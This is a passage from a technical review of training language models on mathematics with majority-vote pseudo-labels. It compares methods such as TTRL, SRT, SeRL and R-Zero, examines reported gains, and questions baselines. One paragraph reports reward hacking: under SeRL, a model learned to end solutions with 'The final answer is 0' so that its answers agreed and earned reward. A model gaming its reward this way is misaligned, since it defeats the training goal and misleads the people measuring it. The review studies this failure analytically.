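| ScPO, round 1 | 61.0% | 71.5% | 17.4% | 25.7% |
| ScPO, round 2 | 63.9% | 71.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |
| Gold pairs, round 1 | 61.4% | 72.9% | 18.6% | 26.9% |
| Gold pairs, round 2 | 64.3% | 72.6% | 20.3% | 26.9% |

After two rounds, ScPO was within 0.4 points of gold-label training on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH when scored on single solutions. With voting, the gaps were 1.5 and 2.3 points. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, ScPO slightly beat gold-label training on MATH with single solutions but trailed it by 4.5 points on GSM8K with voting. Training on pairs chosen by a separate reward model did much worse than either method on GSM8K, reaching 50.1% after two rounds, although that reward model had been trained on GSM8K and MATH data.

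ScPO got this close partly by leaving out hard questions. In the first round, only about 600 of the 6,700 MATH training questions had an answer that won at least half the votes, while the answer key yielded about 2,700 usable pairs. Prasad and colleagues made up some of the difference with 1,200 new problems written by the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. They also used some labels, holding back about 800 labeled questions from each dataset to decide when to stop training and where to set the minimum vote share.

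A second round of training improved the accuracy of single solutions more than that of majority votes. For LMSI, vote accuracy fell by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 2.7 on MATH. Prasad and colleagues attribute the weaker voting results in later rounds to greater agreement among solutions, which leaves fewer errors for a vote to correct. This explains why voting adds less, but does not by itself explain why vote accuracy fell. Either the model's most likely answer changed from right to wrong on some questions, or correct answers that were second most likely stopped winning close votes by luck. A third round of ScPO added at most 0.3 points to single-solution accuracy on each benchmark.

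Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO) also reports an early version of training on the test questions. ZebraLogic consists of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles with no separate training set, so the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B trained on the puzzles themselves, without the solutions, and on variations it wrote. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 11.6% to 18.1% in two rounds of ScPO, just above the 17.2% of the much larger Llama-3-70B. Nearly all of the improvement came on easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard puzzles it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

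### Why rounds gave way to online training

Both methods fix their labels for a whole round. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) classes this cycle of generating, filtering and fine-tuning as offline reinforcement learning, in contrast to online methods, which update the model directly in response to rewards. In LMSI, the last of the 10,000 updates still used solutions and votes from the original PaLM-540B. If the model had learned to solve a question halfway through, the old wrong label would have stayed in the data. Shorter rounds reduce the problem, but each one requires a new batch of samples. Within reinforcement learning, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that labels need to come from the current model even when a frozen model's labels are nearly as accurate.

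Imitation also makes poor use of the samples. LMSI discards solutions that lose the vote, and ScPO uses only one losing solution per question. LMSI takes the most examples from unanimous questions, where all 32 solutions qualify, even though the model already answers those questions consistently. Zelikman and colleagues noted the same problem in STaR, where solutions the model was already confident in gave a weak training signal. But GRPO gives unanimous questions almost no weight.

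Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from Alibaba that reads images as well as text. They used three sets of training questions and averaged accuracy over four visual mathematics benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 49.5%. The ranges cover the three training sets:

| Training method | Majority labels | Gold labels |
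|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on selected solutions | 49.8–50.0% | 49.4–50.7% |
| GRPO | 51.2–53.2% | 51.7–53.2% |

Switching from imitation to GRPO made more difference than switching from gold labels to majority labels, which had little effect in either row. The comparison covers only one model, and differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but LMSI's weakness here seems to have come from imitation rather than wrong labels.

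*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that online training first produces gains similar to those from gold labels, but that performance collapses in longer runs. Researchers have also continued to use preference pairs. *Semantic Voting* (2025) applies them to open-ended tasks such as translation, giving each response a continuous score instead of counting identical answers. In their 2026 study of pseudo-label reliability, Wang and colleagues run DPO online, using majority votes on the test questions as labels.

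## Using agreement with the majority as a reinforcement learning reward

LMSI and ScPO fix their labels for a whole round. Online reinforcement learning takes a new vote after every update or so, using the latest version of the model. Two groups published this method in 2025. Zuo and colleagues released TTRL in April and trained on the test questions themselves. In May, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues described self-rewarded training (SRT) in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applying the same reward mainly to large sets of training questions.

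### The training loop

TTRL and SRT share these steps:

1. Take a batch of questions and sample n solutions to each from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer a_i from each solution.
3. For each question, take the most common answer as the pseudo-label ŷ.
4. Give each solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches ŷ, and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Compute each solution's advantage from the rewards in its group.
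6. Update the model with these advantages.
7. Go back to step 1 with the changed model.

In symbols, the reward is

r_i = 1[a_i = ŷ], with ŷ = arg max_a Σ_j 1[a_j = a]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum counts the votes for answer a. Training with an answer key differs only in step 3, where ŷ is the gold label. If the same solutions supply the votes and the rewards, the average reward on a question is simply the winner's share of the vote. A rising reward curve therefore means rising agreement, whether or not the answers are right.

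It is unclear how much repeating the vote during training helps. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, majority-vote accuracy rose during training, so the later labels were better than the first. But Shafayat and colleagues also trained against labels from a single majority vote over Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers, taken before training began. Accuracy was comparable to that with repeated voting, and training was more stable. This conflicts with the evidence for fresh labels in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*.

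### Five votes out of eight

In the earlier example, five of eight solutions to the Mrs. Lim problem give $616, so the rewards are five ones and three zeros. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. Under GRPO, each of the five majority solutions gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, about +0.775, and each of the other three gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484, about −1.291.

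If five rollouts had left out the leftover milk and answered $700, the advantages would be the same. The update would then reinforce the mistake and make any correct solution in the group less likely.

As agreement grows, the advantages become more lopsided. When seven of eight rollouts agree, each of the seven gets about +0.378 and the eighth gets −2.646. If the eighth is correct, training penalizes a solution that would have received +2.646 with an answer key.

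When all eight solutions agree, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning from the question. An answer key wouldn't help at that point either, since eight wrong solutions would all earn 0, so the advantages would still be zero.

A question can become useful again if a later group contains an answer that differs from the majority, which is more likely in larger groups. If 95% of the model's solutions reach the majority answer, all the solutions in a group of eight will agree about 66% of the time, but in a group of 32 only about 19%. When Shafayat and colleagues ran SRT on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the reward soon approached its maximum and accuracy levelled off. They suggest that the model had settled on an answer to each question and no longer received a meaningful training signal.

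### Votes, rollouts and passes

Two later systems use the same reward on questions that the model writes itself: *SeRL*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), and *R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025). The main settings of the four systems differ considerably:

| | TTRL | SRT | SeRL | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | The test | Mainly training sets | The model, from 500 examples | The model, from no examples |
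| Votes per question | 64 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Rollouts trained on | 32 | 32 | 16 | 5 |
| Temperature in training | 0.6 or 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Main algorithm | GRPO | RLOO | Reinforce++ | GRPO |

TTRL chooses the label by majority vote over 64 rollouts, then trains on only 32 of them. The extra votes make the label more stable, and training on half of the rollouts saves computation.

Zuo and colleagues use more passes over the questions for smaller benchmarks, with 10 for MATH-500, 30 for AMC and 80 for AIME 2024. They reason that the model needs more passes over small, difficult sets to explore enough solutions. Over a full run, the model generates 640 solutions to each MATH-500 question and 5,120 to each AIME question.

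At each step, SRT samples 32 rollouts for each of 16 questions, or 512 in total. Some contain no answer that the parser can read, for example because the solution reached the length limit. Shafayat and colleagues leave these rollouts out of the vote, and drop the question from the update if none of its rollouts has a readable answer. If 12 of a question's 32 rollouts were cut off before giving an answer and the most common real answer had eight votes, counting the missing answers as votes would make the label an empty string.

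### Temperature, batch size and failed runs

Sampling temperature affects both the vote and the training signal. At temperature 0, every group of answers would be unanimous and the model would learn nothing. Zuo and colleagues used 0.6 for most models, but 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and for models already trained to reason at length. They argue that the higher temperature encourages exploration, which matters most on hard benchmarks.

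Zuo and colleagues also describe two failed runs on AIME 2024, which they trace to unsuitable temperature and batch size. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, normally falls during this kind of training as the model concentrates on solutions that reach the majority answer. In both failed runs, it stayed high throughout. So the model needs varied solutions at the start, but the variety has to shrink later. Zuo and colleagues did not test the settings systematically, so the failures suggest that tuning matters but give little guidance on which values are safe.

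*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) more thoroughly compares five rewards that need no labels, including the majority vote, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It varies the temperature, the drift penalty, the number of rollouts and the mini-batch size (the amount of data in each parameter update). The last two were among the settings that mattered most, but accuracy eventually fell with nearly every combination.

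In a further test on seven models, using 32 rollouts or the smallest mini-batches made training break down sooner. More rollouts make the label steadier, but they take more computation and can make the model converge faster on a wrong majority answer.

Training is hard to monitor without an answer key. Zuo and colleagues track entropy, the average reward and the share of rollouts that give the most common answer. These measures would have revealed their failed runs, but the curves can look equally healthy whether a model is settling on right or wrong answers.

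### The penalty for drifting

Most of these systems penalise drift from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from the start of training. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. SRT sets β to 0.001, SeRL to 0.0001 and R-Zero to 0.01.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* derives what the best possible policy would look like under this penalty if the pseudo-label stayed fixed. Relative to the other solutions, every solution that reaches the majority answer becomes e^(1/β) times as probable. If such solutions start with a total probability p, they end with

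p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

For p = 0.625 and β = 1, this gives p* = 0.82, so the penalty would leave room for disagreement. For β = 0.1, p* is above 0.9999, and the coefficients used in practice are at least ten times smaller than that β. A penalty this weak may slow the model's change and discourage unrelated changes in its text, but in this idealised calculation it does almost nothing to stop the answers to a question from becoming unanimous.

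### The choice of algorithm

The reward formula works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 with three algorithms: GRPO; PPO, which trains a second model to predict the expected reward; and PRIME, which also scores steps within a solution. The accuracy curves were very similar.

SRT uses RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the group with five votes out of eight, an agreeing rollout gets an advantage of 1 − 4/7, or about +0.43, and a dissenting one gets 0 − 5/7, or about −0.71. When seven agree, the one dissenting rollout gets −1, compared with −2.65 under GRPO. RLOO therefore puts less weight than GRPO on questions where nearly all the rollouts agree.

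Fang and colleagues compared RLOO and GRPO with Reinforce++, which measures each reward against the average of the whole batch of questions. After three rounds of SeRL with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH-500 was 52.6% with Reinforce++, 51.7% with RLOO and 48.6% with GRPO. They suggest that RLOO does worse because it widens the gap between rewards, which magnifies labeling errors. This explanation is doubtful because, with 16 rollouts, RLOO widens the gap between a solution that agrees with the majority and one that doesn't from 1 to only 1.07, while GRPO widens it to at least 2 by dividing by the standard deviation. The differences in accuracy are also small enough that repeating the experiment could change the order.

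### Where the questions come from

For ordinary training, Shafayat and colleagues used 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and the 17,398 problems in DAPO, most of them from a competition mathematics website. They used the answer keys only for comparison runs, to decide when to stop training and, in one experiment, to select the easiest third of DAPO. Training sets and test sets both depend on people to write the questions, a dependence that SeRL and R-Zero try to reduce or remove.

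SeRL starts with 500 questions from the MATH training set. At each training step, Fang and colleagues show the model a few example questions, a quarter of them from the original 500 and the rest from questions it wrote earlier, and ask it to write new ones. A filter removes questions that are too similar to existing ones, are too long or too short, or refer to pictures. The model then answers each remaining question 16 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If two answers tie, the shorter one is used.

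The filter also drops questions where the majority answer has less than 20% or more than 80% of the votes. Without this rule, the model learned to end its solutions with "The final answer is 0", even after correct working, because all its answers then agreed and earned the reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 11.6% as a result.

Fang and colleagues justify the rule partly by saying that unanimous groups have zero advantage. That is true of GRPO, but it doesn't follow from the formula they give for Reinforce++. If the average reward in a batch is 0.6, every rollout in a unanimous group scores 0.4 above average, so the update reinforces the shared answer whether or not it is correct. Removing questions with unanimous answers therefore matters more for SeRL than it would with GRPO.

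They did not track label accuracy from round to round. On MATH-500, they measured how closely the majority-vote rewards of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct matched the true rewards, and found a cosine similarity of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. When the model instead graded its own solutions on a five-point scale, the similarity was 0.17.

### Label accuracy in R-Zero

R-Zero starts with no questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues make two copies of one model and train them in turn, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each new question ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common answer, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when the answers split five to five, 0.4 when eight match, and 0 when all ten match.

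The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues keep those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and use the majority answers as fixed labels while the Solver trains for 15 steps. R-Zero combines fixed labels, as in LMSI, with reinforcement learning. The filter discards the questions with the strongest agreement because they give little training signal, although their labels would probably have been the most reliable.

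The new questions have no answer key, so stronger models had to judge the labels. For Qwen3-4B-Base, two analyses and a variant in which one model played both roles gave these label accuracies:

| Round | Two models, judged by GPT-4o | Two models, judged by Gemini | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 33.8% |

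The two analyses of the standard version differ by 8 to 14 points, so the exact levels are uncertain, but both show a steep decline. Harder questions explain at least part of the decline. By GPT-4o's grading, the first-round Solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. The Challenger is supposed to find questions at the limit of the Solver's ability, where a majority vote is least reliable.

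Benchmark accuracy didn't follow label accuracy closely. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving through the third round, when about half of its labels were wrong by Gemini's judgement, and got worse in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline after the first round, with about 71% of its labels correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues conclude that no single level of label accuracy triggers the decline.

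### What the training costs

Reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards takes almost no more computation than reinforcement learning with an answer key. Training with an answer key already samples many solutions to each question, typically 16 to 64 according to Shafayat and colleagues, and counting their answers adds very little. TTRL needs extra sampling because it generates 64 solutions but trains on only 32. SeRL and R-Zero also need computation to generate and filter the questions.

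Using majority agreement as the reward reduces the need for labels but may not eliminate it. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small labeled set to decide when to stop training, and in one demonstration they held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, or about 170 problems. Reproducing their final results still takes up to 1,000 hours on H200 GPUs, and the whole project, including failed runs, used about 8,000 GPU hours.

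Training takes much more computation than voting at test time. A 64-sample vote on each of the 30 AIME questions takes 1,920 solutions, while TTRL's 80 passes take 153,600, plus the computation for the updates. For someone who only wants answers to those 30 questions, the plain vote is the natural baseline. Shafayat and colleagues compared majority voting with 32 votes before and after SRT on the test questions, and found that training brought a noticeable but fairly limited improvement, which was larger on the larger test sets.

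Training is more worthwhile if the model will go on to answer many other questions. If one solution from the trained model is as reliable as a 64-sample vote by the original, each new question takes 63 fewer solutions, and after about 2,400 questions the savings equal the sampling used in the AIME run. These savings depend on the improvement carrying over from the 30 training questions to new ones.

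## Gains reported on mathematics problems without labels

TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2% without an answer key. The untrained model could also have scored higher by majority voting, which needs no training, so the gain may be smaller when measured against that baseline. Training on gold labels might have raised the score further.

### Compared with the untrained model

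Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on the questions of each benchmark, then tested it on the same questions. The table gives pass@1 in per cent before and after training, averaged over 16 samples per question at temperature 0.6:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
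| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from an average of 3.9 correct answers to 12.1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more than doubled its score, but by answering only 1.6 more questions correctly. On MATH-500, the gains were equivalent to about 184 more correct answers for the Qwen model and 76 for the Llama model, which chance can't plausibly explain.

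Some scores fell. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points on GPQA, about three of the 198 questions, and Mistral-Nemo fell slightly on AIME 2024. These drops are too small to show that training did harm, but they do show that the method can fail to help.

Zuo and colleagues also tested two models already trained to reason at length, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens instead of 3,072. On AIME 2024, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B rose from 66.7% to 75.0%, and Qwen3-8B, now using its long reasoning mode, rose from 72.5% to 82.5%. These gains amount to 2.5 and 3 questions, averaged over only four samples per question. They suggest that the method isn't limited to models with little prior training, although the evidence is weaker than for the other models.

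### Why the headline changed from 159% to 211%

The first version of the TTRL paper reported a gain of 159% on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the current version reports 211%. The figure rose because Zuo and colleagues changed how they measured accuracy, not because the method improved.

The first version used greedy decoding (temperature 0), with one answer per question. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, or from 5 questions to 13, a gain of about 160%. With such a small base, a single question can change the percentage gain substantially. If the untrained model had solved one more question, the same final score would have been a gain of 117%, and if it had solved one fewer, 225%. Zuo and colleagues took the starting scores from another group's paper, so the starting and final scores may not have been measured with identical settings.

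The current version averages 16 samples per question, or 480 answers in all. About 62 were correct before training and 193 after it. The gain is 27.3 percentage points, close to the 26.6 in the earlier version. The relative gain rose from 159.3% to 211%, mainly because the starting score was lower. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Zuo and colleagues gave the newer percentage in their abstract and the older one on their poster.

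The choice of measure mattered even more for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With greedy decoding, it scored 20.0% on AIME 2024 both before and after training, but with 16 samples its score rose from 7.7% to 15.8%. The current version of the paper still explains why this model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not improve on AIME 2024, although its main results now show that both did.

### Reruns by other groups

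Later researchers have run unmodified TTRL as a baseline for their own variants, so they have little reason to exaggerate its gains. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, tested seven models with three random seeds each and found an average gain of 20.4 points over the untrained models. MATH-500 has a large weight in that average, because three of the six tests are the full benchmark and its two hardest levels, trained on separately.

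For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the final scores closely match the original ones: 41.1% on AIME 2024 and 85.0% on MATH-500. The starting score on AIME 2024 does not. Mehrish and Vascon measured 6.7%, about half of what Zuo and colleagues had found, so their result is a relative gain of more than 500%. Three measurements of the same untrained model therefore range from 6.7% to 16.7%, while the trained scores all fall between 40.2% and 43.3%. Percentage gains say more about the starting measurement here than about the training. (Why a starting score can come out too low is a separate problem.)

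The fall on GPQA also recurred, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropping from 23.5% to 21.2%. DeepSeek-Math-7B fell from 2.6% to 1.7% on AIME 2024, a difference of less than a third of a question, but gained 33 points on MATH-500. Scores on the small tests are noisy. Across random seeds, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.0% on AIME 2024 after training, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

Lin and colleagues reran TTRL on three models that were not in the table above, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They averaged five runs, with four samples per question when testing:

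| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.7 → 13.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 20.6 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 52.1 | 17.3 → 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.1 → 20.0 | 6.4 → 15.6 | 43.6 → 52.4 | 77.2 → 81.0 | 36.3 → 42.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.3 → 36.7 | 1.8 → 33.3 | 19.3 → 71.4 | 52.9 → 89.1 | 19.3 → 57.6 |

The averages rose by 6.8, 6.0 and 38.3 points. The trained scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AIME 2024 and AMC match, to the decimal, figures that Zuo and colleagues had already published, so they may not be independent results. Qwen3-4B's starting score of 3.3% on AIME 2024 is far below the 26.9% that Zuo and colleagues measured for the related Qwen3-8B, and the difference in size alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

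The reruns make it unlikely that the original gains came from a lucky run or an error in one group's code. They also show that instruction-tuned models, which developers have already trained to follow requests, may typically gain closer to 6 points than 20.

### Which models and questions gained most

Qwen models specialised in mathematics made the largest gains in the original experiments. Across the four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained an average of 23.8 points, compared with 14.7 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and 8.2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

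Zuo and colleagues argue that larger models benefit more because their votes produce more accurate rewards. The results support this only weakly. Qwen2.5-32B gained more on average than Qwen2.5-7B, but its final score on AIME 2024 was only 0.7 points higher, equivalent to a fifth of a question. It also scored well below the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 and AMC. Specialised training before TTRL seems to have mattered more than size.

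A model's starting score also affects how much it can gain. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 20.0 points in the original experiments and finished at 80.5%, while the instruction-tuned version gained only 3.8 points in the rerun and finished at 81.0%. On AMC, the base version gained 21.8 points and the instruction-tuned version 8.8, and they finished about four points apart. The comparison is rough because different groups ran the two experiments, but ordinary instruction tuning seems to have already provided much of what TTRL added to the base model.

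*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a sharper divide between models in longer training runs. With majority-vote rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on both mathematics and science questions, but the models without mathematical specialisation failed to make lasting gains. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science at first but lost its gains after 500 steps. These results are compatible with the short-run improvements in Llama and general-purpose Qwen models, but suggest that those improvements may not last.

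Easier questions gained more than hard ones. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by its five official difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each:

| Level | Before | After | Gain in points | Average response length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 45.4 | 2,339 → 624 tokens |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 43.2 | 2,125 → 614 tokens |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 40.0 | 2,121 → 672 tokens |
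| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 26.2 | 1,775 → 784 tokens |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 16.8 | 1,751 → 985 tokens |

Zuo and colleagues take the decline as evidence that the model had too little knowledge of the harder problems to learn from its own votes. This fits the finding that wrong majorities become more common as problems get harder. In Mehrish and Vascon's experiments, gains also fell between the two hardest levels, from 32.3 points on level 4 to 23.2 on level 5 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 21.4 to 8.2 for DeepSeek-Math-7B.

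Before training, however, the model scored lower on level 1 than on level 3, although level 1 is easier, and its level 1 responses were the longest. Some of the improvement on level 1 probably came from learning to finish and present an answer.

Separate training may also understate what the model can do on hard questions. The five scores from separate training have an unweighted average of 64.3%, while training on all 500 questions together gave 73.0%. The easy questions may have helped the model with the hard ones, or the larger set may have allowed more updates.

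Across their three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, Lin and colleagues found that only 0.7% of questions started with less than 15% of answers correct and ended with at least half correct. The models already answered another 44.5% of questions reliably and continued to do so. The starting accuracy is an average over the first three checkpoints, so the count leaves out anything a model learned in the first few steps. Even so, most of the lasting gains seem to have come from questions that the model could already sometimes solve.

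### Compared with the untrained model's vote

The model's majority-vote accuracy before training is a stricter baseline than its single-solution accuracy (pass@1). If training only makes the model give its most common answers more often, pass@1 rises, but a vote by the model before training would have been just as accurate. On GSM8K, LMSI's pass@1 after training was close to the model's majority-vote accuracy before training.

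Zuo and colleagues drew 64 samples per question and report that, after TTRL, a single solution from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was on average more accurate than a 64-sample vote by the untrained model on every benchmark, by what they call a considerable margin. Voting over the trained model's solutions raised accuracy further. If these results hold generally, training saves the computation needed for voting and also produces correct answers on questions where the original vote was wrong.

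Their most dramatic example is harder to accept. They say that on AMC, single solutions from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B beat the untrained model's 16-sample majority vote by more than 20 points. Their main results put the trained model at 48.9%, so the untrained model's vote would have to score below 29%, hardly better than its single solutions. But Liao and colleagues measured the untrained model's 16-sample vote at 49.4%.

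With the votes that Liao and colleagues measured as the baseline, the picture for this small model is mixed:

| Benchmark | Untrained, vote of 16 | After TTRL, single solution |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| AMC | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| MATH-500 | 65.0% | 73.0% |

Training clearly beats the majority vote only on MATH-500. The groups may have used different sampling settings for their votes, which would explain their conflicting AMC results. But a margin that can fall from 20 points to zero is too sensitive to the baseline to be strong evidence.

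Shafayat and colleagues found that SRT brought only limited gains over the majority vote when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on test questions. But they compared 32-sample votes before and after training, whereas Zuo and colleagues compared single solutions after training with a vote before training.

This difference in measures exaggerates the gap between the results in one respect. Pass@1 can double while the vote's accuracy improves only a little, so TTRL's gain over single solutions isn't directly comparable to SRT's gain over the vote. But the difference in measures doesn't explain the disagreement about the vote itself. A vote is usually at least as accurate as a single solution from the same model. If single solutions from the trained model beat the vote from before training by a wide margin, a vote by the trained model should normally beat it by at least as much.

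Differences in setup probably explain the rest. Zuo and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 in their main evaluation and excluded the least likely tokens, while Shafayat and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 without that restriction. They also used different numbers of votes, learning rates and reinforcement learning algorithms. Any of these could change the majority vote before training or how much the model learned, and the published comparisons don't show which one mattered.

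SRT gains more on larger test sets, possibly because the model can improve beyond the original vote only by applying what it learns from one question to another. Thirty AIME questions give it much less to transfer than 500 MATH problems.

### Compared with training on gold labels

A comparison with training on correct answers gives a better idea of how much wrong votes reduce accuracy. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with majority-vote rewards (TTRL) and, separately, with the benchmark's own answers. Because the second run trains the model on the answers to its test questions, it is used as a practical upper limit for training on those questions and not as a test of general ability. Accuracy under TTRL stayed close to that of the second run throughout training.

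That is a strong result for MATH-500, but it covers only one model and a benchmark where the majority vote is usually right. It doesn't show that majority labels would do nearly as well on AIME, where they are wrong much more often.

Zuo and colleagues also list models that other groups trained on separate labeled questions. With greedy decoding, some of the 7-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

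| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Labeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with TTRL | 43.3% | 67.5% | 84.2% | None |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 43.3% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 8,900 |
| LIMR-7B | 32.5% | 63.8% | 78.0% | 1,400 |
| PRIME-Zero-7B | 16.7% | 62.7% | 83.8% | 230,000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 16.7% | 53.0% | 83.6% | 3.1 million |

Zuo and colleagues write that TTRL surpassed all of these models on AIME 2024, although Oat-Zero-7B has the same score. The larger problem is that each TTRL score comes from a model that had practised on that test, while the other models took all three tests without such practice. They acknowledge that this difference in setup makes the comparison seem unfair. The comparison is useful to someone with one batch of questions to solve, but it provides little evidence about whether pseudo-labels can replace gold labels in general training.

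SRT gives a fairer comparison. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of the three SRT training sets, once with votes and once with gold labels, and tested both versions on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. They averaged pass@1 over the three tests, with 32 samples per question. The results depended on the training set:

- On MATH, SRT matched the peak accuracy of gold-label training, within statistical uncertainty.
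- On the older AIME problems, it again matched gold-label training, and on individual tests it was similar or better over ten passes through the data.
- On DAPO, it improved at a similar rate at first but reached only about 75% of the final accuracy of gold-label training.

At its best point, SRT roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy on all three training sets. For DAPO, if the untrained accuracy is one unit, SRT reached about two and gold-label training about 2.7. SRT therefore delivered roughly 60% of the improvement that gold labels did, a less favourable comparison than the 75% figure.

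These are also peak scores. On DAPO, SRT peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then declined, while the model trained on gold labels kept improving.

They repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, which is twice the size and had different initial training. SRT was stable on MATH, gave mixed results on the older AIME problems and again declined on DAPO. So SRT's match with gold labels on MATH seems fairly robust for these Qwen models, but its match on AIME may be specific to the smaller one.

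### Transfer to questions outside the training set

The SRT comparisons also show that the gains can carry over to new questions, since the model never trained on the AIME or AMC tests used to score it. When it trained on the MATH problems without gold labels, it improved on MATH-500, which Shafayat and colleagues had held out, about as much as it did when trained with them.

TTRL's gains also carried over to other benchmarks, although its training sets were much smaller. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others with greedy decoding. Accuracy rose substantially on all of them. They conclude that the model had not simply overfitted to its training questions, since overfitting would normally leave other scores unchanged or lower them.

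The evidence rules out memorised answers as the whole explanation, because the answer to an AIME question does not help with a different problem from MATH. But it does not establish that the model became better at mathematics, since a model would also improve on every benchmark if it learned to write more concisely, finish within the token limit and put its answer where the parser can extract it.

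## Whether weak baselines or leaked test data explain the gains

The gains on MATH-500 and AIME may not reflect better mathematical ability. A poor prompt or a tight length limit may have lowered the untrained models' scores. Some models may improve under almost any reward, in which case the majority vote explains little of the gain. The models may also have seen the test questions and their solutions before these experiments. Evidence supports all three explanations, and more than one can be true.

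### Starting scores that depend on the prompt

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compares the untrained model's score in each of seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with the developer's official figure or a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers substantially underreported the starting score. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under a proper evaluation.

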